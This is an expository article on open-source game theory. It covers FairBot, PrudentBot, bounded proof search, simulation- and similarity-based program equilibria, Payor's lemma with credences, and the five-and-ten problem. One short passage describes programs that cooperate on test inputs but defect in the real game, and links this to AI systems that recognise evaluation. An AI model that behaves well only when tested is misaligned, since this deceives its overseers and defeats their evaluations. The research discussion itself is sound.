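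Two FairBots would have defected against each other only if neither could prove that the other cooperates. Because FairBot can't be exploited, a player who switched to another program could never get 5 against it, so two FairBots are in a program equilibrium where each gets 3.

The argument doesn't assume that the two programs have the same code, so the FairBots may be written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues add that they may even use different proof systems, as long as everything provable in some suitable common system is provable in both, and the common system can prove this. Two FairBots would still cooperate if one used PA plus "PA is consistent" and the other used PA plus "PA is inconsistent".

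*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* discusses another route to cooperation, suggested by Andrew Critch and based on Payor's lemma. Let x be "both players cooperate". By the lemma, if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. To see why, note that x implies □x → x, so if x is provable, □x → x is provable too. By the assumption, x then follows, so PA proves □x → x. Since PA proves □x → x, it also proves □(□x → x), and the assumption gives x. The proof needs no self-referential sentence. To use the lemma, a designer would change FairBot slightly, so that it cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x, which means that if mutual cooperation is provable, both players cooperate.

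### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which ignores its input and always cooperates. It gets 3 when it could have got 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

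CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but the proof needs PA+1's extra axiom, which is that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it can't rule out that it also proves the opposite, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PrudentBot then needs only a proof that FairBot cooperates, and the two reach cooperation by the same circular argument as two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, but they wouldn't if both tests used PA.

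The table gives each program's payoff against four opponents. A rewritten copy has different code but follows the same rule.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | Rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs its test of how the opponent plays against a third program. Suppose that a program's move depends only on what PA proves about how the opponent plays against it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the program cannot treat the two opponents differently and must cooperate with both.

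Barasz and colleagues use the example of someone with a cold to argue that defecting against CooperateBot isn't unfair. She would prefer to stay at home, and going out would help the virus spread to her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever she does. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay a virus. The example supports defecting against things whose behaviour doesn't depend on a prediction of one's own behaviour. It is less convincing for a person who cooperates unconditionally on principle, though a player who cares about that person's welfare would have different payoffs and might not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

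### Searches that stop

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so bounded FairBot looks only at proofs of at most k characters and defects unless one of them proves that the opponent cooperates. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

With k = 10, the program defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, because no relevant proof is that short. With a large k, one might still expect two copies to defect, because the first would have to prove that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and a proof with infinitely many layers would not fit within any limit. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen, and about 95% guessed that the search would reach its limit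 and the program would defect.

They were wrong for large k, because Critch (2016) had proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let φ[k] be a statement about a number k, and let □ₖφ[k] mean that φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters. Suppose the proof system proves □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some k₁. Then, for every k above some threshold k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters.

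Let φ[k] be "bounded FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find the proof and cooperate. The proof system can prove this implication from the program's code for all k at once, so the theorem applies. For k above the threshold, the proof therefore exists, and both copies cooperate and get 3 each.

The proof of the bounded theorem follows the same outline as the proof of Löb's theorem, but it also has to keep track of lengths, because showing inside the system that a sentence has a proof may take more characters than the proof itself. The argument still works because most of it is a general proof covering every k. Applying that proof to one value requires writing out k, which takes about log k symbols. A trillion, for example, has only 13 digits. The lengths therefore grow like powers of log k, and for large enough k they are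 far below the limit of k.

Here too, the two programs can differ. Critch showed that bounded FairBot cooperates with a broad class of opponents, roughly those that always cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. Critch and colleagues also adapted the result to programs that use randomness. In their example, each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For q of at least ½ and large k, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. When q = 0.95, this lower bound is 0.9, and the probability is about 0.9025 if their random choices are independent.

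Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in bounded FairBot gives CUPOD, or CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two copies with a large k defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them defect, and by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. They do so even though CUPOD looks nicer than FairBot, since it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt and never takes advantage of one that cooperates. With a large k, both programs end up making the opposite of their default move in self-play.

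### How large must the limit be?

Critch's theorem shows that the threshold exists but does not give its value. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists finding that value as an open problem. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of P can be when □P → P has a proof k symbols long. An upper bound polynomial in k and the length of P, with explicit constants, would let a designer calculate a limit that is certain to be large enough.

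Levine suggests starting with one proof system and two copies of bounded FairBot. The first step would be to establish a condition called internal domination, which Critch's theorem requires, and the second would be to calculate a threshold using a repaired version of the cooperation argument. Levine leaves the details of both the condition and the repair to a separate collection of open problems. Judging by its name, the condition requires that the system itself be able to prove that the search limit outgrows the proof lengths the argument needs. A more modest start would be to run bounded searches in a weak proof system and record the smallest k at which two simple programs cooperate.

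Current estimates of proof length are loose even for easy facts. Critch and colleagues remark that proving DefectBot defects shouldn't take more than a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, in any reasonable proof language.

### One proof system, checked by machine

Critch and colleagues let the proof system be any that extended PA and handled proofs efficiently enough. For example, it had to be able to verify any proof using another proof of proportional length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, instead fixed one system, S, and proved what they needed about it. They replaced the proportional bound with a weaker one, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose lengths grow like powers of log k.

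They also wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. It runs to about 159,000 lines, with 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. The polynomial bound alone took 96,000 lines. The kernel checked the proofs, so readers do not have to trust the agents, but they do need to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should. If those definitions are right, the cooperation of two bounded FairBots is a theorem about S that rests on no unproved efficiency assumptions. The theorem still applies only above a threshold that nobody has calculated.

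#### Bounded FairBot against its mirror image

Critch and colleagues had conjectured that bounded FairBot defects against its mirror image, while the mirror image cooperates. The symmetry argument for this has a gap. It says that if exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, they should make opposite moves, and bounded FairBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. But exchanging the moves in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. If the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof about 0 might be shorter than the corresponding proof about 1, so one program's proof search could succeed while the other's failed.

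Duclaux and colleagues designed S so that this cannot happen. They added to PA a symbol for each move and an axiom that one of these symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. They included this axiom in both orders and measured a proof's length by counting its symbols. They also named programs so that exchanging the two move symbols turns a program's name into the name of its mirror image. Exchanging the move symbols throughout any valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length.

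Swapping cooperation and defection everywhere turns bounded FairBot into its mirror image and the mirror image into bounded FairBot. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other, so one cooperates and the other defects. Bounded FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it must be the one that defects. This holds for every k.

In this match, bounded FairBot searches for a proof that its mirror image cooperates, and the mirror image searches for a proof that bounded FairBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program can find its proof, however large k is. If bounded FairBot found its proof, it would cooperate, and if the mirror image found its proof, it would defect.

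For large k, a player choosing between these two programs should submit bounded FairBot whichever one the opponent submits. Against bounded FairBot, it gets 3 and the mirror image gets 0. Against the mirror image, bounded FairBot gets 5 and the mirror image gets 1. When both players make this dominant choice, each gets 3, whereas the dominant choice in the original game gives each player 1.

#### A program that always defects

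Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example from the 2022 paper. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. It seems designed to defend against exploitation, but for large k it defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot and left the proof as an easy exercise.

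The mistake concerns the meaning of "if". In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a few more steps turn a proof that DIMCID defects into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, then its opponent defects". DIMCID defects when it finds that second proof. The claim that DIMCID defects is thus self-fulfilling, so by the bounded theorem it has a short enough proof. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's program, so DIMCID defects even against CooperateBot and gets 5, not the 3 that the exercise implied.

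This also settles how bounded FairBot plays against DIMCID, a question the 2022 paper left open. DIMCID defects, so bounded FairBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates and defects too.

#### Proving that a search fails

PrudentBot is harder to make finite than FairBot. It needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its own proof search fails. A search through proofs of up to k symbols is a finite calculation, so when the search fails, S can always prove that it failed, but that proof may be much longer than k symbols.

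The proof can't always fit within the same limit. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so if S is sound, the search fails and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must therefore be longer than k symbols, because the search would have found a shorter one.

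Duclaux and colleagues constructed a bounded PrudentBot whose two proof searches are both limited to k symbols. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended. Its moves against bounded FairBot and against its own copy depend on whether certain proofs about failed searches fit within k symbols. If they fit, both programs cooperate in each match, and if not, both defect. Showing that they fit would settle the open question of whether S can prove, in only about n symbols, that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols. The original PrudentBot avoided this question by using a stronger system for its second test. PrudentBot is attractive in theory because it cooperates with FairBot and its own copies without rewarding CooperateBot, but the bounded version has not been shown to cooperate with either.

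Similar questions arise for other programs. The Lean work covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's match against itself. It settles 69 of them for large enough k, and the other nine depend on proofs that a search fails.

### Soundness, search and readable code

FairBot's safety depends on its proof system being sound, not just consistent. Suppose a FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, so the opponent defects. But the false axiom lets the FairBot prove that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0. Errors in the software that checks proofs, or a false description of the opponent's code, could have the same effect. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial feature of their setting.

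The search is a more immediate practical problem. The simplest method tries every string up to the limit, and with only two symbols there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of length 1,000. Duclaux and colleagues say that completing such a search is computationally impractical, so they proved theorems about the programs to establish the outcomes instead of running them.

Critch and colleagues reply that their results do not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof of their cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. A player could also send a suggested proof with her program, since checking a proof is much faster than finding one. This makes proof-based cooperation feasible for programs whose designers have prepared for each other. Critch and colleagues concede a trade-off between speed and how much the two implementations can differ. A program that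 recognises only proofs about familiar designs would have some of CliqueBot's fragility.

Even a fast proof search fails if the opponent is certain to cooperate but its code is too complicated for a short proof that it will. Bounded FairBot then defects and gets 5, while the opponent gets 0. Critch and colleagues regard this as useful because it rewards players for submitting programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. It also means that two complicated programs meant to cooperate may defect against each other. An agent can avoid needing a proof by simulating the opponent or acting on partial information about it, but these approaches raise other difficulties.

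### Choosing among equilibria

Program equilibrium allows mutual cooperation but does not rule out mutual defection. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium when FairBot is available, because a player who switches to FairBot against DefectBot still gets 1. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but it is not a reason for either player to expect the other to submit FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria among eight programs, using slightly different payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) and allowing players to choose their programs at random. Where a result depended on a proof that a search fails, they assumed that the proof was too long to find. Mutual cooperation was certain in one group of equilibria, had a probability of 11/18 in a second, and never happened in a third. In every equilibrium in the first group, each player submitted bounded FairBot with a probability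 of at least 1/9. It was the only program that appeared in all of them, because enough players have to punish defection to make it unprofitable.

No program is best against every possible opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets a payoff of 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues think nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no satisfactory way to exclude such opponents and then prove that PrudentBot does best against the rest.

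The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a favourable case, since mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for both players to aim at. In other games, versions of FairBot can leave the players with a bargaining problem. Suppose two people want to meet, one preferring a café and the other a park. The first submits a program that goes to the café if it proves that the other program will go there, and otherwise stays at home. The second does the same for the park. Neither program goes to the other's preferred place, so neither finds the proof it needs, and both stay at home.

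## How should an agent treat an opponent whose move it cannot prove?

Bounded FairBot defects against every opponent whose cooperation it fails to prove, even one that almost certainly cooperates. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about what the program will do before a proof is available, and suggests using a logical inductor to provide it. The agent would use the inductor's current price for the sentence "the opponent cooperates" as its credence, p.

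### What a credence justifies

Suppose the agent assigns probability p = 0.9 to its opponent cooperating. If p is the same whatever the agent does, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p = 2.7 and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4p = 4.6. Defecting is better by 1 + p for any value of p, so an agent that reasons this way has more reason to defect the more it expects its opponent to cooperate.

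The result changes if the opponent's move depends on the agent's own. Let a be the credence that the opponent cooperates if the agent does, and b the credence that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 1 + 4b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, cooperating earns 2.7 against 1.4. In general, cooperating is better when a is greater than (1 + 4b)/3:

| Credence that the opponent cooperates with a defector (b) | Credence that it cooperates with a cooperator (a) must exceed |
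|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1, which is impossible |

An agent can be quite unsure of its opponent's move and still do better by cooperating, as long as it expects the opponent to punish defection.

The price of "the opponent cooperates" gives the agent neither a nor b, and it is hard to say where the agent should get credences that depend on its own move. But a program's designer can make the opponent's move depend on her program's move, because the opponent's program can respond to hers. FairBot responds to proofs, but a program can also respond to a simulation.

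### Simulating the opponent

If two programs each simulate the other before choosing a move, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without simulating, with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies play, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating the other, which ends the chain. With ε = 0.1, the chain contains 10 programs on average and has more than 100 about once in 38,000 games. The chance that it never ends is 0. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 3 each.

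A constant cooperator also gets 3 against this program. A constant defector gets 5 in the tenth of games where the program cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.4. An opponent that defects at random in one game in ten averages 2.92, still less than 3. An opponent can't cooperate only in simulations, because a simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one. With these payoffs, two copies of the program form a program equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3. Above that, the program cooperates outright so often that an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally.

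Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable. It averages 0.9 against a constant defector, instead of the 1 it could have got. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises that average to 0.99, but the chain between two copies then averages 100 programs.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. He generalises the method to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game. Like FairBot, the tit-for-tat program does not exploit CooperateBot. The AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) covers ways to avoid this.

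Simulation works on programs too complicated to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as an example. But the simulating player has to run the opponent to the end, so simulation fails against an opponent that computes for longer than the player can. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be faster than mutual simulation if it first tries hypotheses that would bypass the loop of programs reasoning about each other.

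The two approaches are compatible. If there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate. The simulation would then show FairBot cooperating, so the simulating program would cooperate too. The simulating program therefore cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem, its cooperation is provable.

### Three or more players

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts two new runs whenever it does not stop. If the probability of stopping, ε, is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 others on average, and the simulations may multiply forever. A program could instead simulate one opponent picked at random, but then it might be unable to determine which player to punish. If player 2 defects in that simulation, it may only be punishing player 3 for defecting in a simulation that player 2 ran.

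Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a time step at random. If it draws the first step, which happens with probability ε, it moves without simulating anyone. At any later step, it simulates all the players at every earlier step, giving them its own list of random numbers with some of the first entries removed. The process has to end because each simulation is at an earlier step than the program that runs it. The program then responds to the whole history of simulated moves, as a player in a repeated game would. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and a program that stores their results has a finite average running time.

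Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare code, like CliqueBot, can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least their minimax payoff. The minimax payoff is the most a player can get when all the others try to minimize it, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. Cooper and colleagues later proved that simulating programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, if all the programs read the same list of random numbers.

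If each program has its own random numbers, the players cannot coordinate their punishments. Cooper and colleagues show that, roughly, the programs can then sustain an outcome only if no player gains by deviating with some probability q when each of the others independently notices the deviation with probability q.

Their example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability ¾, and any one player's simulations show it defecting either at every step or at none. Each of the other two then sees it defect with probability ¾, independently of the other, so both hire a lawyer in only 9/16 of games. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating.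 The others could punish him by defecting instead of hiring a lawyer, but he would still average about 10.66.

This problem disappears if every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, because punishments then do not need to coincide. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes such programs can reach is still an open question.

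### Acting on a belief about the opponent's program

Both proof and simulation require the opponent's code. A player may know much less, perhaps only which company built the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be.

Their version of bounded FairBot considers every program that it believes could be its opponent. For each one, it searches for a proof that the program would cooperate if that program knew for certain whom it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold that represents its caution.

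Suppose α is 0.6 and the program's belief assigns probability 0.7 to CooperateBot and 0.3 to DefectBot. The program finds its proof about CooperateBot, so it cooperates, and if the opponent is DefectBot, it gets 0. The original FairBot could not be exploited because its proofs were about its actual opponent, whereas this program's proof may be sound but about a different program. Even when the opponent is one of the programs that passed, the proof shows only what that opponent does when it is certain whom it is facing. In the real game, the opponent acts on a belief of its own.

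If its belief is held fixed, the program also does better by defecting, for the same reason that an agent with a fixed credence p does. The threshold rule is worth using only if the opponent could distinguish a program that uses it from one that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any move she might want, some other program makes that move given that belief and looks to her opponent exactly like the first. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the ordinary game's equilibria in which each player picks a definite move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

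To prove this, suppose the opponent's program plays the move m in such a program equilibrium. The player can swap her program for one that looks the same but makes her best reply to m. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays m. In equilibrium the swap can't raise her payoff, so she must already have been making her best reply. The same is true of her opponent, so their moves form an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

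Suppose a player learns about her opponent only by running it on test inputs. A program that cooperates on all of these and defects on everything else will look to her just like a reliable cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter opportunism only if the program can't tell them apart from the real game, and they connect this with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

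They also calculated how much information about an opponent is needed for cooperation among the eight programs whose equilibria they had worked out, using the same payoffs. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 (no information) to 1 (full identification). Some signals made programs with similar behaviour hard to tell apart, and others did this for programs with similar code.

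| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, signals about behaviour | Transparency needed, signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on the same assumption about failed searches as before, but they show that cooperation can survive considerable doubt about who the opponent is.

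### Cooperating with similar programs

An agent may need only a single number to decide whether to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each program see only a measure of how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold θ, and her program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each player.

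If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9 so as to defect a little more often. This creates a gap of 0.1, which both programs observe. Her program now cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, and the opponent's only if it is at most 0.9. She gains something from defecting more often, but the gap makes her opponent defect more often too.

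Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. The paper's example pays a lone defector 4, and with that payoff she loses by lowering her threshold. With a payoff of 5, she gains, unless the measure counts the gap between the thresholds double:

| Payoff for defecting alone | Weight on the gap | She cooperates | Opponent cooperates | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 |
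| 5 | 1 | 80% | 90% | 3.08 |
| 5 | 2 | 70% | 80% | 2.94 |

With the weight doubled, no other change of threshold helps her either, so mutual cooperation is again an equilibrium. A measure of similarity therefore has to be sensitive enough to offset the temptation to defect.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves that a suitable similarity measure can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff. The measure in the proof is 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, and each program punishes the other player if the measure is 1. This is a form of CliqueBot's test and is fragile in the same way.

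More natural measures of similarity allow fewer equilibria, which makes it easier for players to settle on one. The paper proves that the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if no program looks more similar to a given program than a copy of that program does, and if some further conditions hold. The theorem covers symmetric games in which each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of 4 is such a game, because 4 + 0 = 3 + 1, but the version with a payoff of 5 is not.

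Players may still fail to find the cooperative equilibrium. When Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues randomly initialized two machine-learning policies and let them take turns improving against each other, the policies generally ended in mutual defection. Policies first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents reached equilibria with partial cooperation.

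### Payor's lemma with credences in place of proofs

Two FairBots cooperate because a proof of their cooperation would bring it about. A similar argument would be useful for agents that act on high credence, but Löb's theorem does not provide one. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski notes that an agent can be confident that its belief about a claim is accurate while thinking the claim itself unlikely. Under Löb's theorem, by contrast, a proof system can prove that its proofs of a claim are reliable only if it can prove the claim. Cooperation based on the theorem can also fail when one agent's proof system is slightly stronger than the other's, even if both agents are confident that both systems are sound.

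Payor's lemma is more promising. By this lemma, if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. It then follows from the lemma that a group does cooperate if it provably cooperates whenever it has verified its own trustworthiness. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the resulting proofs of cooperation are about a third as long or complex as those that use Löb's theorem.

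Demski proves a version for credences in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. Let B(s) mean that the credence in s is above some fixed level c, such as 0.9. He assumes two rules:

- If the system proves s, it proves that the credence in s is 1.
- If the system proves that s implies t, it proves that the credence in t is at least as high as the credence in s.

The lemma is that if the system proves B(B(x) → x) → x, it proves x. The proof is the same as for the original lemma, except that these two rules replace the facts about PA. Since x implies B(x) → x by logic alone, the second rule shows that B(x) implies B(B(x) → x), which by assumption implies x. So the system proves B(x) → x. By the first rule, its credence in that sentence is 1, so B(B(x) → x) holds and x follows.

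The second rule is weaker than what the proof of Löb's theorem needs. That proof combines a belief in "s implies t" with a belief in s to get a belief in t. If the credence in each is just above 0.9, the credence in t may be only just above 0.8, so each such step weakens the conclusion. In Payor's lemma, the system proves x → (B(x) → x) outright, so no confidence is lost.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) applies the lemma to three agents with different thresholds for cooperating. Suppose the highest threshold is 0.9. Each agent cooperates if its credence in the following claim is above its own threshold: if the credence that the group will cooperate is above 0.9, then the group will cooperate. By the lemma, all three cooperate.

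It is unclear whether any reasonable credences obey Demski's rules. Giving every sentence a credence of 1 satisfies them but is useless. Adding other natural rules might produce a contradiction, because the sentences can refer to their own credences, such as "my credence is below 0.5". *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) also examines which rules such credences should obey.

Kumar tried to settle the matter using a consistent system that Christiano proposed in 2012. Kumar assumed that this system gives a sentence probability 1 exactly when the sentence is provable. Demski replied in a comment that this is false. Christiano's system must give probability 1 to the sentence "my probability is less than 1", which is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the article's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

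Demski's first rule is also a problem for logical uncertainty because it requires a credence of 1 in every theorem, including theorems about what an opponent's program will do. A logical inductor approaches that only in the limit. *Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles*, an unpolished draft, raises the same objection to Christiano's system. The lemma also requires a proof that every member of the group follows the required rule, so a player who can prove nothing about her opponent cannot use it.

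A reader's comment on Kumar's article relaxes the requirement that the agents cooperate for certain. If the credence that each of three agents cooperates is above 0.9, the credence that all of them do is above 0.7, and an argument like Payor's can still work at that lower level. But it shows only that the agents assign a high credence to cooperation. Demski points out that this is a reason to expect cooperation only if their credences are reliable. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, he looks for a general procedure that would choose actions by a probabilistic version of the lemma, and says that he does not yet know how to derive one.

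## How can an agent choose when its own action is one of the facts it is unsure of?

An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs to know how likely its opponent is to cooperate if the agent cooperates, and how likely if the agent defects. A logical inductor's conditional prices seem able to supply both probabilities. But with or without an opponent, an agent makes only one of its possible moves, and it is not obvious what keeps its beliefs about what would follow from the others sensible.

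### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that only wants money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It should take the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent that can reason about its own program may not. If the agent works out that it will take the $10, its credence that it takes the $5 is 0. Its credence in any outcome given that it takes the $5 is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so it cannot compare the notes.

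An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Surprisingly, an agent that searches for long enough always finds one and takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

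1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search succeeds, so it takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and so its condition is false.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem P therefore has a proof.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but the statement that taking the $10 leads to nothing is true only because the agent never takes it. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, discusses the problem for agents that act only after proving that an action achieves their goal. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside and checks that they are valid. Someone can still make it choose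 badly by giving it a spurious proof.

An agent could instead search through proofs about what each note is worth, shortest first, and act on the first one it finds. It would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But in a more complicated environment it might find a spurious proof first, because genuine proofs get longer while spurious ones hardly do.

Making the agent slightly uncertain of its own action often doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster, and goes left. Its credences are all well defined, but it can't use them to work out what would happen if it went right in its normal state. People can have equally absurd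 beliefs. Someone who knows she will take $10 rather than $5 may think she would take the $5 only if she were blind. That belief is harmless because the $5 is the worse option, but a formal agent can get stuck with such a belief about the better option and so reject it.

### Bets that are never settled

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that an agent using a logical inductor can also get stuck this way. The agent gets a utility of 0.5 from the $5 and 1 from the $10. Each day it uses the inductor's prices to work out its expected utility conditional on each action. It takes the $5 if the expected utility of doing so is higher, and otherwise takes the $10.

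One might hope that such an agent would learn to take the $10, but Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which it ends up taking the $5 for ever. He uses the standard algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader bets on conditional prices. Each day goes as follows:

1. The trader bets heavily enough to set the expected utility at about 0.5 if the agent takes the $5, and at about 0 if it takes the $10.
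2. The agent compares the two expectations and takes the $5.
3. The agent's utility is 0.5, as the trader predicted, so the bets conditional on the $5 cost the trader nothing.
4. The condition of the other bets is false, so everyone gets their money back.
5. The trader is as rich as before and does the same the next day.

Other traders may know that taking the $10 would give the agent a utility of 1. Suppose the wealthy trader sells, for a cent each, contracts that pay $1 if the agent takes the $10 and gets a utility of 1. The others buy as many as they can afford, but they have too little money to move the price much. When the agent takes the $5, they get their cents back, so they earn nothing from being right about the $10 and never gain the influence to correct the price. The wealthy trader's success doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because no trader makes unlimited profits.

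In a comment on the article, Sam Eisenstat replied that a modified inductor would avoid the problem in this instance. It assigns probability 1 to everything already proved and keeps its probabilities consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". "If the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1" is easy to prove, so "the agent takes the $10 and its utility is 1" must have the same probability as "the agent takes the $10". As long as that probability is above 0, the expected utility of taking the $10 is 1, however rich the trader who disagrees is.

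Eisenstat also pointed out that the example is only an illustration. Researchers want to use inductors for problems where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. A player whose opponent is too complicated to prove anything about faces such a problem, and Eisenstat's modification doesn't help her.

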